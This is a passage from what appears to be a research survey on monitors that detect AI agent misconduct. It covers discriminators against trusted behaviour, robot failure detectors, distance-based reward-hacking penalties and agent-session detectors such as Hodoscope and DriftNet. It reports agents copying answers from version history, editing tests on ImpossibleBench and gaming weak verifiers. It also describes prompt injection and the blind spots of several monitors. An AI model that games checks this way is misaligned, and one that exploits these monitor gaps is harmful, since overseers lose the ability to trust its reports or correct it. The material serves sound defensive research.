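| Energy-based detection | 10.4% | 65.6% | 18.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% |

Training on outliers helped greatly on average. However, when CIFAR-10 was the trusted dataset and CIFAR-100 the foreign one, the discriminator let through more foreign images than the ordinary classifier did. With the datasets swapped, it let through 95.3% of the foreign images, which is no better than guessing. The discriminator had learned to separate trusted images from the outliers in its training set, which helped little with foreign images that were closer to the trusted ones.

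Li and colleagues found the same limit when they trained a network with a background class. The trusted classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the background class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network flagged bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters or mice, which resemble the trusted classes more than they resemble cups.

For the coding company, outliers could be sessions from other agents, or engineers' sessions edited so that the final report contradicts the test results. Training on the edited sessions would help the monitor detect false reports, but would probably help little with hidden changes to a configuration file. A provenance discriminator is the same kind of detector, with the policy's own sessions as the outliers.

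### A discriminator as a warning score for protein designs

Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023) tested this choice of outliers in the laboratory in *Beyond the training set*. (They are a different group from the one that developed VARL.) They designed variants of a virus shell that carries genes into cells for gene therapy. They trained a model to predict how well each variant delivers genes, then searched for variants with high predictions. Such a search tends to move toward variants for which the model is wrong. This resembles reward hacking, where a policy can learn to exploit errors in its reward.

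The researchers measured about 5,000 variants from all stages of the search. The search had accepted only variants that a second model predicted would form a working shell. The share that actually formed one fell as the search went on, and most variants from the later steps were non-functional.

The study compared two warning scores. The first was the disagreement among several prediction models, a trusted-only score. The second came from a classifier trained to separate the prediction model's original training data from the designs the search produced. The classifier's score rose steadily with the prediction errors, while disagreement did not track them reliably. The classifier also separated working variants from non-functional ones more clearly.

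To choose designs, the researchers discarded variants whose warning score was above a cut-off, then took the 100 with the highest predictions. They measured regret, the gap between the best variant in the whole collection and the best among those 100. Filtering by the classifier consistently gave lower regret than filtering by disagreement, and for some cut-offs the regret was zero.

This classifier is the closest analogue in this section to a provenance discriminator, and it predicted real failures better than a trusted-only score did. However, the conditions favoured it, because failures were common, whereas the coding company expects one harmful session in 10,000. The classifier also scored the same designs it was trained on, so the experiment did not test it on designs from a later search.

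Damani, Brookes and colleagues say that 1/T(x) would have been a more appropriate score than the density ratio, because a prediction model's errors should depend on how rare a design is in the training data, not on how often the search proposes it. They used the discriminator because T(x) is hard to estimate for long protein sequences, and argued that rarity would account for most of the difference in score between similar designs.

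### Monitors for robots

The best working examples of monitors built without recorded failures come from robotics. Most use successful runs of the policy itself, which correspond to the audited sessions in the coding example.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a system that combines two monitors built from successful runs and a written description of the task. Across simulated and real tasks, Sentinel detected over 97% of failures whose types its developers had not specified in advance.

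The first monitor looks for erratic behaviour. The robot plans several actions ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so each new plan overlaps in time with the previous one. The monitor samples many plans at both moments and measures the statistical distance between the two sets over the overlapping steps. It adds these distances up during the run:

η = D(plan 1, plan 2) + D(plan 2, plan 3) + …

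The detector raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold set on successful runs. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of those runs, about 5% of similar successful runs should cause a false alarm.

The second monitor is a vision-language model that judges from a video of the run whether the robot is making progress. It can catch a robot that moves consistently but puts an object in the wrong place, which the consistency monitor tends to miss. On a set of failures mostly of this kind, the consistency monitor alone detected 44%. Adding the second monitor raised detection to 93% and increased the false-positive rate by seven percentage points.

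Agia and colleagues also tested three detectors that compare camera images with those from successful runs. In a simulated box-closing task, they changed the box's size and proportions, and the robot still succeeded in 41% of attempts. All three detectors flagged every one of those successes. The consistency monitor flagged between 3% and 15% of them, depending on the distance formula. It was less affected by novelty because it compares the policy with itself and uses trusted runs only to set the threshold.

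Later work found that this consistency score does not carry over reliably to newer robots. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to π0.5, a large policy that follows written instructions. The AUROC was 0.477 in simulation and averaged 0.45 on a real robot, both slightly worse than guessing.

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) obtained more mixed results on six real tasks. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On one policy, the area for Sentinel's score was 0.98 on a task with cups and 0.18 on a task with a drawer. On π0.5, it was 0.84 on a task with blocks, so the near-chance result of Bhardwaj and colleagues may depend on the tasks as well as the policy.

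Seligmann and colleagues proposed a consistency score that compares single plans and requires less computation, and combined it with the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's own features from its training data. The distance score can detect a robot that moves smoothly in an unfamiliar situation, and the consistency score can detect one that hesitates in a familiar situation. Each score alone worked well on only some tasks, while the combination worked well on nearly all of them.

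Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to measure progress directly by training a linear model on π0.5's internal activations to predict the fraction of the task remaining. They used only successful demonstrations. For a run of T steps, the target at step t is 1 − t/T. The suspicion score is the predicted fraction minus the fraction that would normally remain at that time, so it rises when the robot falls behind schedule.

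In simulation, this progress score distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.909 on familiar tasks and 0.900 on tasks left out of its training. A detector based on the likelihood of the same activations scored 0.904 on familiar tasks but only 0.634 on new ones. On the real robot, the progress score did worse than chance at pouring coffee beans without spilling, with an AUROC of 0.26, perhaps because a few spilled beans hardly changed the activations.

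The strongest recent results come from a robot with narrow, well-defined tasks. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations of four surgery-related tasks. The model learns to predict the camera image four steps ahead from recent images and the robot's commands. The monitor scores how far the actual image departs from that prediction.

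This monitor is related to a likelihood score, but it scores each image given what the robot had just seen and done. An otherwise ordinary image can therefore raise an alarm if it shouldn't have followed from the last command. The researchers tested 20 kinds of failure, including dropped objects, blood on the lens and tissue that moved unexpectedly. The best-documented version of the monitor detected 95.6% of failures with 2.5% false alarms. When they repeated the training with different random seeds, the average results were slightly worse.

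| Monitor | Test | Failures detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (Agia and colleagues) | Closing a box in simulation, erratic failures | 100% | 13% |
| Sentinel (Agia and colleagues) | Pushing a chair, real robot, 10 successes and 10 failures | 100% | 10% |
| Surgical monitor (Huang and colleagues) | Four tasks, wrist camera, average of four training runs | 93.4% | 4.7% |
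| Progress score (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | Six simulated tasks | 64% | 5% |

The tests differ too much for the table to rank the monitors. In his dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) points out that successful runs can support a limit on false alarms, but a guarantee of detecting failures would require examples of failure. He also warns that combining two monitors so that either can raise an alarm can increase the rate of false alarms.

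These robots failed by hesitating, stalling, dropping things or meeting conditions they could not handle. A coding agent that tampers with tests may do none of this. Its plans can be consistent and its progress steady, and the session may end sooner than an honest one. Like the surgical monitor, the company could check whether each command makes sense given the previous command's output, but the robot results are weak evidence of how well this would detect deliberate misconduct.

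### When to use which

A trusted-only detector can rank sessions from the agent's first day, but setting its threshold is harder. Both Sentinel and the surgical monitor used successful runs of the deployed policy to set theirs, even though the surgical monitor's model was trained only on human demonstrations. If the coding company set a threshold using its engineers' sessions, the agent's different style could push most of its harmless sessions over it. Until the company has checked some of the agent's work, it should use the scores only to decide which sessions to read first.

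In the four-behaviour world described earlier, a trusted-only score works better than a discriminator. The trusted source produces long plans (N) and harmful sessions (C) equally rarely, so an ideal likelihood score gives both the same top rank. Reviewers who open 1,000 of these 5,100 sessions at random will find about 20 harmful ones. They would find none in the ideal discriminator's top 1,000, because it ranks every long plan above every harmful session.

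The discriminator works better when misconduct is not especially rare among trusted people, because only a comparison with the agent's own sessions can show that the agent does it more often, as in the earlier example of deleted tests.

Upgrades to the agent also affect the choice. A likelihood model of the engineers' work stays the same when the agent changes, so the company can use it to compare versions. But developers must refit scores computed from the policy's own activations, such as those of Seligmann and colleagues, for each version. They must also retrain a discriminator, and until the company has enough sessions from the new version to do so, the trusted-only score may be the only one available.

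## Whether distance from trusted behaviour indicates harm

All the monitors discussed so far assume that behaviour further from the trusted source is more likely to be harmful. Researchers can test this in simulations where they know the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, but train the policy on a proxy reward that only approximates it. In these tests, distance from a trusted policy often exposed crude reward hacking. It was much less reliable at telling a hack from a genuine improvement, because both can take a policy far from its starting point.

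### Comparing whole policies

The earliest close test of the assumption is Polynomaly, the 2022 benchmark from Pan and colleagues described earlier. They trained policies of various sizes on flawed rewards and estimated each policy's true reward using 5 to 32 runs. One researcher then labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with the others', and the team left out ambiguous cases. They chose a small or medium-sized model as the trusted policy because smaller models in these simulations earned a reasonable true reward without reward hacking.

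Write p(a) for the unknown policy's probability of taking action a in a given situation, and q(a) for the trusted policy's. One measure of the gap between them was

½ Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))², summed over all actions a,

which the benchmark calls the Hellinger distance. It is 0 if the policies agree completely and 1 if they would never choose the same action. Another measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two. Each detector summarised the gaps over a run by their mean or by their range, the largest minus the smallest. The last three columns of the table give AUROC.

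| Task and flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging traffic, speed replaces commute time | 7 of 23 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
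| Pandemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

When the reward measured speed instead of commute time, the policy learned to keep cars from joining the motorway. A person watching the road would easily notice this, but the two mean distances detected it little better than guessing. In the pandemic task, larger policies imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection. The range did much better there, perhaps because it would register one day of sharp disagreement that a mean over 200 days would dilute.

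The samples are too small to establish which detector is best. With nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, an AUROC of 0.89 means the detector ordered 24 of 27 pairs correctly. But developers who do not know the true reward would have to choose a distance measure in advance, and a reasonable choice could give them a detector no better than chance.

The Polynomaly detectors judge whole policies, so they are closer to a check before release than to a monitor that picks out harmful sessions.

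### Small differences that add up

Comparing actions one situation at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a policy that chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy reward favours saving money on insulin, so the policy tends to give slightly less than the trusted policy would at the same glucose level, and the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures detects this drift because the policy spends most of its time at glucose levels that the trusted policy rarely reaches.

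They also prove that, for a broad class of distance measures, no penalty on action-by-action distance can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their counterexample includes a good situation and a bad one from which the policy cannot return. Suppose the trusted policy moves from good to bad with probability 1% at each step, and a new policy with probability 2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the new policy spends about a third less time in the good situation and a third more in the bad one. If the moves become rarer and the discount factor rises to match, the difference in actions shrinks towards zero while the shift in time stays at about a third.

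The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt, because the policy does not affect which prompts arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the comparisons to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. A monitor for a coding agent should therefore receive both the agent's commands and the state of the project, such as how many tests are still active.

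### What a small distance can guarantee

Under some conditions, a small distance between occupancy measures limits how much harm a policy can do. Let T and P now stand for the trusted and new policies' occupancy measures, scaled to add up to 1. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ P(s, a) · [P(s, a)/T(s, a) − 1],

or the average density ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. Suppose that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r, above zero, over the trusted policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

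true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where each gain is the new policy's average reward minus the trusted policy's, in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy.

The proof has three steps.

1. Split the standardised proxy reward into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder. Under the trusted policy, the remainder has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r².
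2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from T to P can raise the average of any quantity with variance v by at most √(v · χ²). The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the proxy gain.
3. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

In the four-behaviour world, treating each session as one step, χ² is about 25. The harmless long plans account for nearly all of it, and the harmful sessions contribute less than 0.01. With r at 0.5, the proxy reward would have to rise by 4.3 standard deviations before the theorem ruled out a loss of true reward. If the developers added long plans to the trusted data at the policy's rate, χ² would fall to about 0.14 and the required gain to about 0.33 standard deviations, but the agent would do as much harm as before.

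The theorem rules out a loss when the distance is small and the proxy gain is large. A large distance removes this guarantee but does not imply a loss. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any r between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but the lower bound never rises above zero. The theorem also does not apply if the policy does anything that the trusted policy never does, because χ² is then infinite.

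The rate of a rare harm can rise by a large factor while χ² stays very small. Suppose an agent matches the trusted source except that it doubles the rate of harmful sessions from one to two in 10,000. Then χ² is only 0.0001, which developers could hardly distinguish from zero with a realistic number of sessions.

### The density ratio as a training penalty

To use the theorem in training, Laidlaw and colleagues estimate χ² with a provenance discriminator whose output for each step approximates log(P/T). Their method, ORPO (Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization), gives the policy the reward

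proxy reward − (λ/√χ²) · P(s, a)/T(s, a),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As in adversarial imitation, the discriminator and the policy train in alternation. Like VARL, ORPO builds the discriminator's score into the reward, but it applies the penalty to every step.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using chi-squared penalties at the best strength tested.

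| Task | No penalty | Trusted policy | Penalty on action distance | Penalty on occupancy distance | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57,380 | −2,280 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Glucose | −599,000 | −72,600 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, the traffic policy blocked the on-ramp. Human drivers almost never stop there indefinitely, so the density ratio for this behaviour is very high and the penalty discourages it. In the glucose task, only training with the occupancy penalty produced a policy better than the trusted one, as expected from the drift in glucose levels.

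On the traffic and glucose tasks, the occupancy penalty achieved more than 80% of the improvement from training on the true reward. On the pandemic task, it achieved only about 11%. This is likely because pandemic policies that do much better than the trusted one also behave very differently from it, so the penalty discouraged them along with the hacks.

These results are good evidence that the density ratio can identify some serious hacks, but neither these experiments nor the VARL experiments tested a frozen discriminator as a monitor. The researchers also chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which developers would not normally have.

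### Assuming the worst about unfamiliar behaviour

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, developed a more cautious method. They assume that the true reward could be any function with correlation r to the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. With both rewards standardised, the policy maximises

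r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²),

where m is its average proxy reward.

In this worst case, if two behaviours earn the same proxy reward, the one with the higher P/T has the lower true reward. Distance then indicates harm because the method assumes the worst about the true reward. A developer may reasonably assume this out of caution, but the assumption is not evidence that unfamiliar behaviour is usually harmful.

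On some tasks, policies trained with the original ORPO method still spent time in situations that the trusted policy never reached. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an undertrained discriminator, which received only a few updates each time the policy changed. When they trained it more thoroughly, the policies spent much less time in those situations, and their worst-case rewards improved.

In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator's outputs stayed small for every policy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have had too little training or been unable to recognise rare events. Low scores at deployment could also have either cause. More data would help only slowly, because the error in their theoretical guarantee shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

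### When an improvement is as far away as a hack

A penalty on distance can work only if it discourages hacks more than genuine improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested this in four small grid worlds. In one, the agent should collect diamonds and avoid rocks, but flipping a switch makes the observed reward for a rock ten times that for a diamond. In each world, the paper compared a safe policy trained in a version without the hack, a hacking policy, and an improved policy trained on the true reward.

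They asked whether any penalty weight λ would give the improved policy the highest value of

observed reward − λ · distance from the safe policy.

The weight must be small enough for the improved policy to beat the safe one, and large enough for it to beat the hacking one. Write g for a policy's gain in observed reward over the safe policy and d for its distance from it, with subscripts I for the improvement and H for the hack. If both gains are positive and the hack's is larger, a suitable weight exists only when

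d_H/d_I > g_H/g_I.

For example, if the improvement raises the observed reward by 4 and the hack raises it by 20, the hack must be more than five times as far from the safe policy.

The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. The researchers turned the learned values into two kinds of policy. A softmax policy favours better actions without always taking the best, while a near-greedy policy takes the best action except for occasional random moves.

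| Policy type and distance | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 combinations, no weight worked in any run. In the other seven, the suitable weight could differ between runs, so a single weight might not have worked for all of them.

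The test is stricter than monitoring requires. A monitor ranks the hack as more suspicious than the improvement whenever the hack is further from the trusted policy, however large the hack's reward. Some of the zeros may therefore be cases where a monitor would rank the two correctly. The test also considered only three finished policies, and training with the penalty might find a partial improvement that beats all of them. Laidlaw and colleagues improved on the trusted policy in their own version of the tomato task, raising the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17.

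A company that set one distance threshold to block large hacks could easily block large improvements too. The risk grows as the agent outperforms its demonstrators.

Opryshko and colleagues propose MCVL, a method that evaluates what a change would achieve instead of how far it would move the policy. Before the agent learns from a new experience, MCVL forecasts the policy with and without it. It then scores both forecasts using a model of reward and long-term value first trained on hack-free data, and rejects the experience if including it would lower the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. However, the method can fail if the model already scores the hack highly, for instance because the proxy reward was wrong in the initial data.

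### The same record under two different truths

Two studies of glucose control show why distance alone cannot determine what counts as harm. For Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward is the patient's health, and the hack saves money on insulin. Pan and colleagues had instead used health risk as the proxy and the total cost of treatment as the true reward. Their larger models protected health better but counted as misaligned because they used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. A policy that gives more insulin than the trusted one could thus be an improvement in the first study and a hack in the second, at the same distance.

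Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They consider a language model trained with a verifier that accepts every correct answer but may accept some wrong ones. The monitor has access to the complete training record, including all prompts, answers and verdicts, as well as the model's parameters and gradients. They compare two cases, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are hacks.

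1. Training starts from the same model under both truths.
2. With the same random choices, it draws the same prompt and the model gives the same answer.
3. The verifier returns the same verdict, because its rule is the same under both truths.
4. The model makes the same update, so the two records still match and the argument repeats.

A monitor with access only to this record must therefore raise alarms equally often whether or not hacks exist, so its detection rate equals its false-positive rate. Knowing that hacks exist would not help identify them, because swapping the hacks and the correct answers among the accepted answers would leave the record unchanged. Any verdict on a particular answer would be right in one case and wrong in the other.

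Trusted demonstrations add information that this monitor lacks, since they rule out possibilities in which the demonstrated behaviour is bad. But they don't establish whether behaviour they barely cover is harmful. In the four-behaviour world, long plans and harmful sessions are equally rare in the trusted data. If the long plans were the harmful sessions instead, the discriminator would train on the same data and give the same scores.

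Moya and colleagues also show that a penalty for moving away from a reference policy limits the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose a verifier accepts both a right and a wrong answer. The reference policy gives the right answer 60% of the time, and the current policy gives it 90% of the time. Pulling the current policy back towards the reference makes it wrong more often. A monitor based on distance would rate the 90% policy as more suspicious than one that had never improved.

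The proof rules out a guarantee, but a monitor may still succeed at a particular task. Audits can rule out one of the possible truths, and so can knowledge of the task, as when a developer knows that the agent must never delete tests. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and errors earlier in the sequence, so the model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

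### Which harms appear as distance

A coding agent's misconduct will stand out if the monitor's inputs include it, the trusted engineers rarely do the same thing, and the agent's honest work is more like theirs than the misconduct is. For example, deleting most of a test suite will stand out if the deletion appears in the monitor's inputs, the engineers almost always keep their tests, and the agent otherwise works much as they do.

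Gradual damage is harder to detect. In each session, an agent might remove one more error check than an engineer would, until the program has hardly any left. Each session would look nearly normal. A monitor could detect the trend by comparing the project's current state with the states that trusted work usually produces, although a legitimate redesign could also change the project substantially.

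Some harm consists entirely of ordinary actions. Engineers change access settings when a customer asks them to, and an agent might make the same change without permission. If the discriminator receives only the change as input, it gives both cases the same score. If it also receives the customer's request, it can learn that trusted engineers make this change only when asked, provided the demonstrations include enough requests for the change and enough requests for other things.

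Distance is least useful when the agent finds a new way to do the job. A faster program might come from a better algorithm or from code that recognises the benchmark and returns stored answers. Both may be equally far from anything the engineers wrote. A reviewer could tell them apart by testing whether the program works on new inputs.

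## Monitoring language-model agents

No study appears to have deployed a discriminator trained to tell an agent's sessions from trusted ones. The closest match, a tool called Hodoscope, compares groups of agent runs and shows a person the actions that set one group apart. Its developers used it to find a previously unreported form of cheating after inspecting at most 12 actions. Other learned detectors score well on agent sessions, but they were trained on benign sessions or labelled failures, so their results are weaker evidence for the proposal.

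### What a monitor can read

Which harms a monitor can detect depends on which records of a session it receives.

| Record | Access needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (commands and their results) | A log of traffic between the agent and its tools | What the agent tells the user |
| Messages to the user | The conversation log | Actions the agent does not mention |
| Written reasoning | Cooperation from whoever runs the model | Thinking that the model does not write down |
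| Internal activity | The network itself, while it runs | Little, but the record is hard to interpret |

Tool calls are the easiest data to obtain. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) collects them at the gateway that passes requests between an agent and its tools, because a company may be unable to see the prompts or reasoning of an agent it deploys.

Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. However, Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

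Access also affects what a monitor can do about a problem. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) distinguishes monitors that read a log from defences that control the running agent. Log-reading monitors work with any agent whose tool calls are logged, but they cannot block an action that has already happened. Defences that control the agent can pause it, or rerun it with some information removed to see whether it still takes the same action.

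Checking an agent while it works causes delay. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, timed a language-model judge at about 4 seconds per check and a small classifier at 1.19 milliseconds. For a coding agent that waits for a check before each of 40 commands, the judge would add 160 seconds to the session and the classifier about a twentieth of a second. At one check per session, 100,000 sessions would require 111 hours of computing time with the judge and two minutes with the classifier. A compromise is to check every few steps, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *TrajAD*. When the monitor raises an alarm, their proposed system rolls the agent's work back to the step before the error.

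In AI control, a monitor supplies a warning, which has to trigger some other measure, such as blocking the command, undoing the change or asking a person. The warning must arrive while that measure can still help. A flag at the end of the session leaves time to restore a test that the agent deleted, but it comes too late to prevent a leak if the agent has published a password.

### Comparing groups of runs

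*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that highlights differences between models' behaviour without needing a definition of misconduct. This can reveal misconduct because misconduct is often distinctive. If one model exploits a loophole in a set of test tasks and other models mostly do not, the exploit will be over-represented in that model's runs.

1. Sort the runs into groups, such as different models on the same tasks, and split each run into single actions.
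2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines, what the agent did and why, without file names or other details of the project.
3. Convert each summary into a list of numbers and place it on a two-dimensional map, so that similar actions lie close together.
4. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
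5. Show a person the map with the over-represented regions in red, or a ranked list of actions to inspect.

When one group comes from the policy and the other from a trusted source, step 4 computes the difference P − T, whereas a discriminator's score depends on the ratio P/T. The difference gives less weight to rare behaviour. In the four-behaviour world, the difference is about 0.149 for the ordinary behaviour B, 0.050 for the harmless long plans N and only 0.0009 for the harmful sessions C.

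The ranked list partly corrects for this. Each new entry is the action with the highest value of

weight of its density difference × distance to the nearest action already on the list.

If the four behaviours formed tight clusters at equal distances on the map, a reviewer would see one example of B, then one of N, then one of C. An ideal discriminator would instead rank about 5,000 long plans ahead of C in a day's 100,000 sessions. A company that uses a discriminator could likewise have reviewers read a few examples of each unusual behaviour instead of working down the scores. This only works if C forms a cluster, and Zhong and colleagues caution that misconduct in very few runs may not form one.

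Zhong and colleagues made their new discovery on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. The project's version history still contained the original code. When they compared the available models, a cluster of history searches stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, which had been finding and copying the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost 12 to 13 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the smaller drops probably amount to two tasks each.

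The reference group included the other affected models, so it contained the same misconduct. The tool still highlighted this misconduct because MiniMax-M2.5 did it more often, as Metodiev and colleagues' formula for contaminated samples would predict.

The researchers also rediscovered two known problems. iQuest-Coder used a similar history exploit on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, where the relevant commands made up 79 of 4,006 actions. GPT-5 cheated on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks have no honest solution. Comparing these runs with its runs on the original tasks revealed several kinds of cheating, including editing tests and writing code to handle special cases.

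Zhong and colleagues measured the saving in review effort by counting how many actions a person would inspect before reaching the first clear case of misconduct. The table shows averages over ten repetitions.

| Benchmark | Hodoscope | Same tool, without comparing groups | Outlier detector fitted to the other groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 20 | 91 |
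| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 87 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the effort by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. But the version that favoured dense regions of the map without comparing groups did about as well on Commit0 and SWE-bench. The evidence that comparing groups helps therefore comes mainly from ImpossibleBench, where results without the comparison varied widely between repetitions.

The outlier detector, which is similar to the trusted-only detectors described earlier, learns clusters from the other groups and ranks the target group's actions by how poorly they fit. It was slower than Hodoscope on all three benchmarks and slower than random order on SWE-bench, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its main setting. They suggest that it cannot distinguish a one-off oddity from a pattern that the target group repeats.

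Summarising the actions also helped. Without the summaries, the first case on SWE-bench fell from rank 3 to rank 31, perhaps because the map then grouped actions by project instead of purpose. This is evidence that a good feature map, such as the summary, can make the comparison much more useful.

Like the proposal, Hodoscope compares behaviour by source, but it trains no discriminator, and nobody had vetted its reference groups as safe. Its tests used stored benchmark runs and measured the time to a first discovery, not a detection rate or false-positive rate. Misconduct was also fairly common, at 1.1% of actions on ImpossibleBench and 2.0% on SWE-bench.

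One small test shows why such a tool can be useful alongside a language-model judge. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge an action in which an agent searched a project's history for the correct fix. The model rated the action as not suspicious, calling the search "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after the researchers showed it a report describing the exploit.

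### Detectors trained on agent sessions

TraceAegis learns from benign sessions alone. (Its developers call it "provenance-based", by which they mean the history of an agent's tool calls, not who produced them.) It first works out which tools normally come before others, then splits each session into short standard sequences. A language model turns these sequences into rules, such as one that sends patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. At deployment, TraceAegis flags a session if it contains a new sequence or breaks a rule.

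The developers of TraceAegis tested it on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, it detected 96.3% of abnormal clinic sessions, compared with 77.7% when DeepSeek-V3 judged the sessions directly. The reported precision and accuracy imply a false-positive rate of about 3% on the clinic tasks and 7% on the purchasing tasks. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 sessions in which testers had disturbed the agent's normal sequence of steps.

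These agents follow fairly fixed workflows, averaging about five tool calls in benign clinic sessions and nine in purchasing sessions. A coding agent has many more legitimate ways to do its job. Rules about the order of commands might catch an agent that writes its report before running the tests, but new and harmless sequences would probably be common.

TrajAD is a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on labelled faults to recognise agent sessions that contain an error and identify the step where it began. To create the faulty sessions, Liu and colleagues took about 32,000 successful ones, introduced an error into a copy of each, and had a language model continue from there. The errors included faulty reasoning, pointless loops and carrying on after the task was finished. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and altered sessions, TrajAD found 82.5% of the altered ones with a precision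 of 82.9%. It identified and described the exact error step in 53.75% of cases, compared with 5.54% before fine-tuning.

TrajAD's labels may partly reflect where a session's text came from, not just whether the session is faulty. In every faulty session, a language model wrote the part after the error, while the normal sessions kept their original endings. The detector could therefore have learned to recognise a change of author. Detection results were similar on a type of task left out of training, but this does not rule out that possibility, because the same procedure produced those faulty sessions. The faults also mostly reflect incompetence rather than misalignment.

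DriftNet learns from labelled attacks to detect indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. A small network takes as input every step of the session and whether the agent's action involves an address outside the user's known contacts. It classifies the whole session as compromised or not, and labels each step as benign, as the point where the attack entered, as serving the attacker, or as containing an attack that the agent resisted.

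On 1,722 test sessions, DriftNet detected 98.5% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary benign sessions. It also flagged 2.9% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious, such as one with a genuine security warning. It flagged none of the 218 sessions in which the agent had read an injected instruction and ignored it, while a simple classifier based on keywords and counts flagged 17% of them.

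The resisted attacks are a useful test of whether a detector responds to harm or just to an unusual situation, because the malicious text is present but the agent's behaviour is fine. DriftNet was trained on labelled examples of this difference. A provenance discriminator would have no such labels, and it could flag a session simply because trusted people had rarely encountered an injected instruction.

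DriftNet gave 11 of its 12 missed attacks a probability below 0.12, and 12 of its 14 false alarms a probability above 0.99. Lowering the threshold would therefore catch few of the missed attacks, and most of the false alarms would be near the top of a reviewer's list ranked by probability.

One language model generated all of DriftNet's data, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain report a shortcut in it. The sessions take place in invented settings, each with its own names and companies. Guessing the most common label for each setting would classify 86.9% of sessions correctly, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the most common label overall. DriftNet's input includes those names, so part of its overall accuracy could come from them, though they would not help it find the step where an attack entered.

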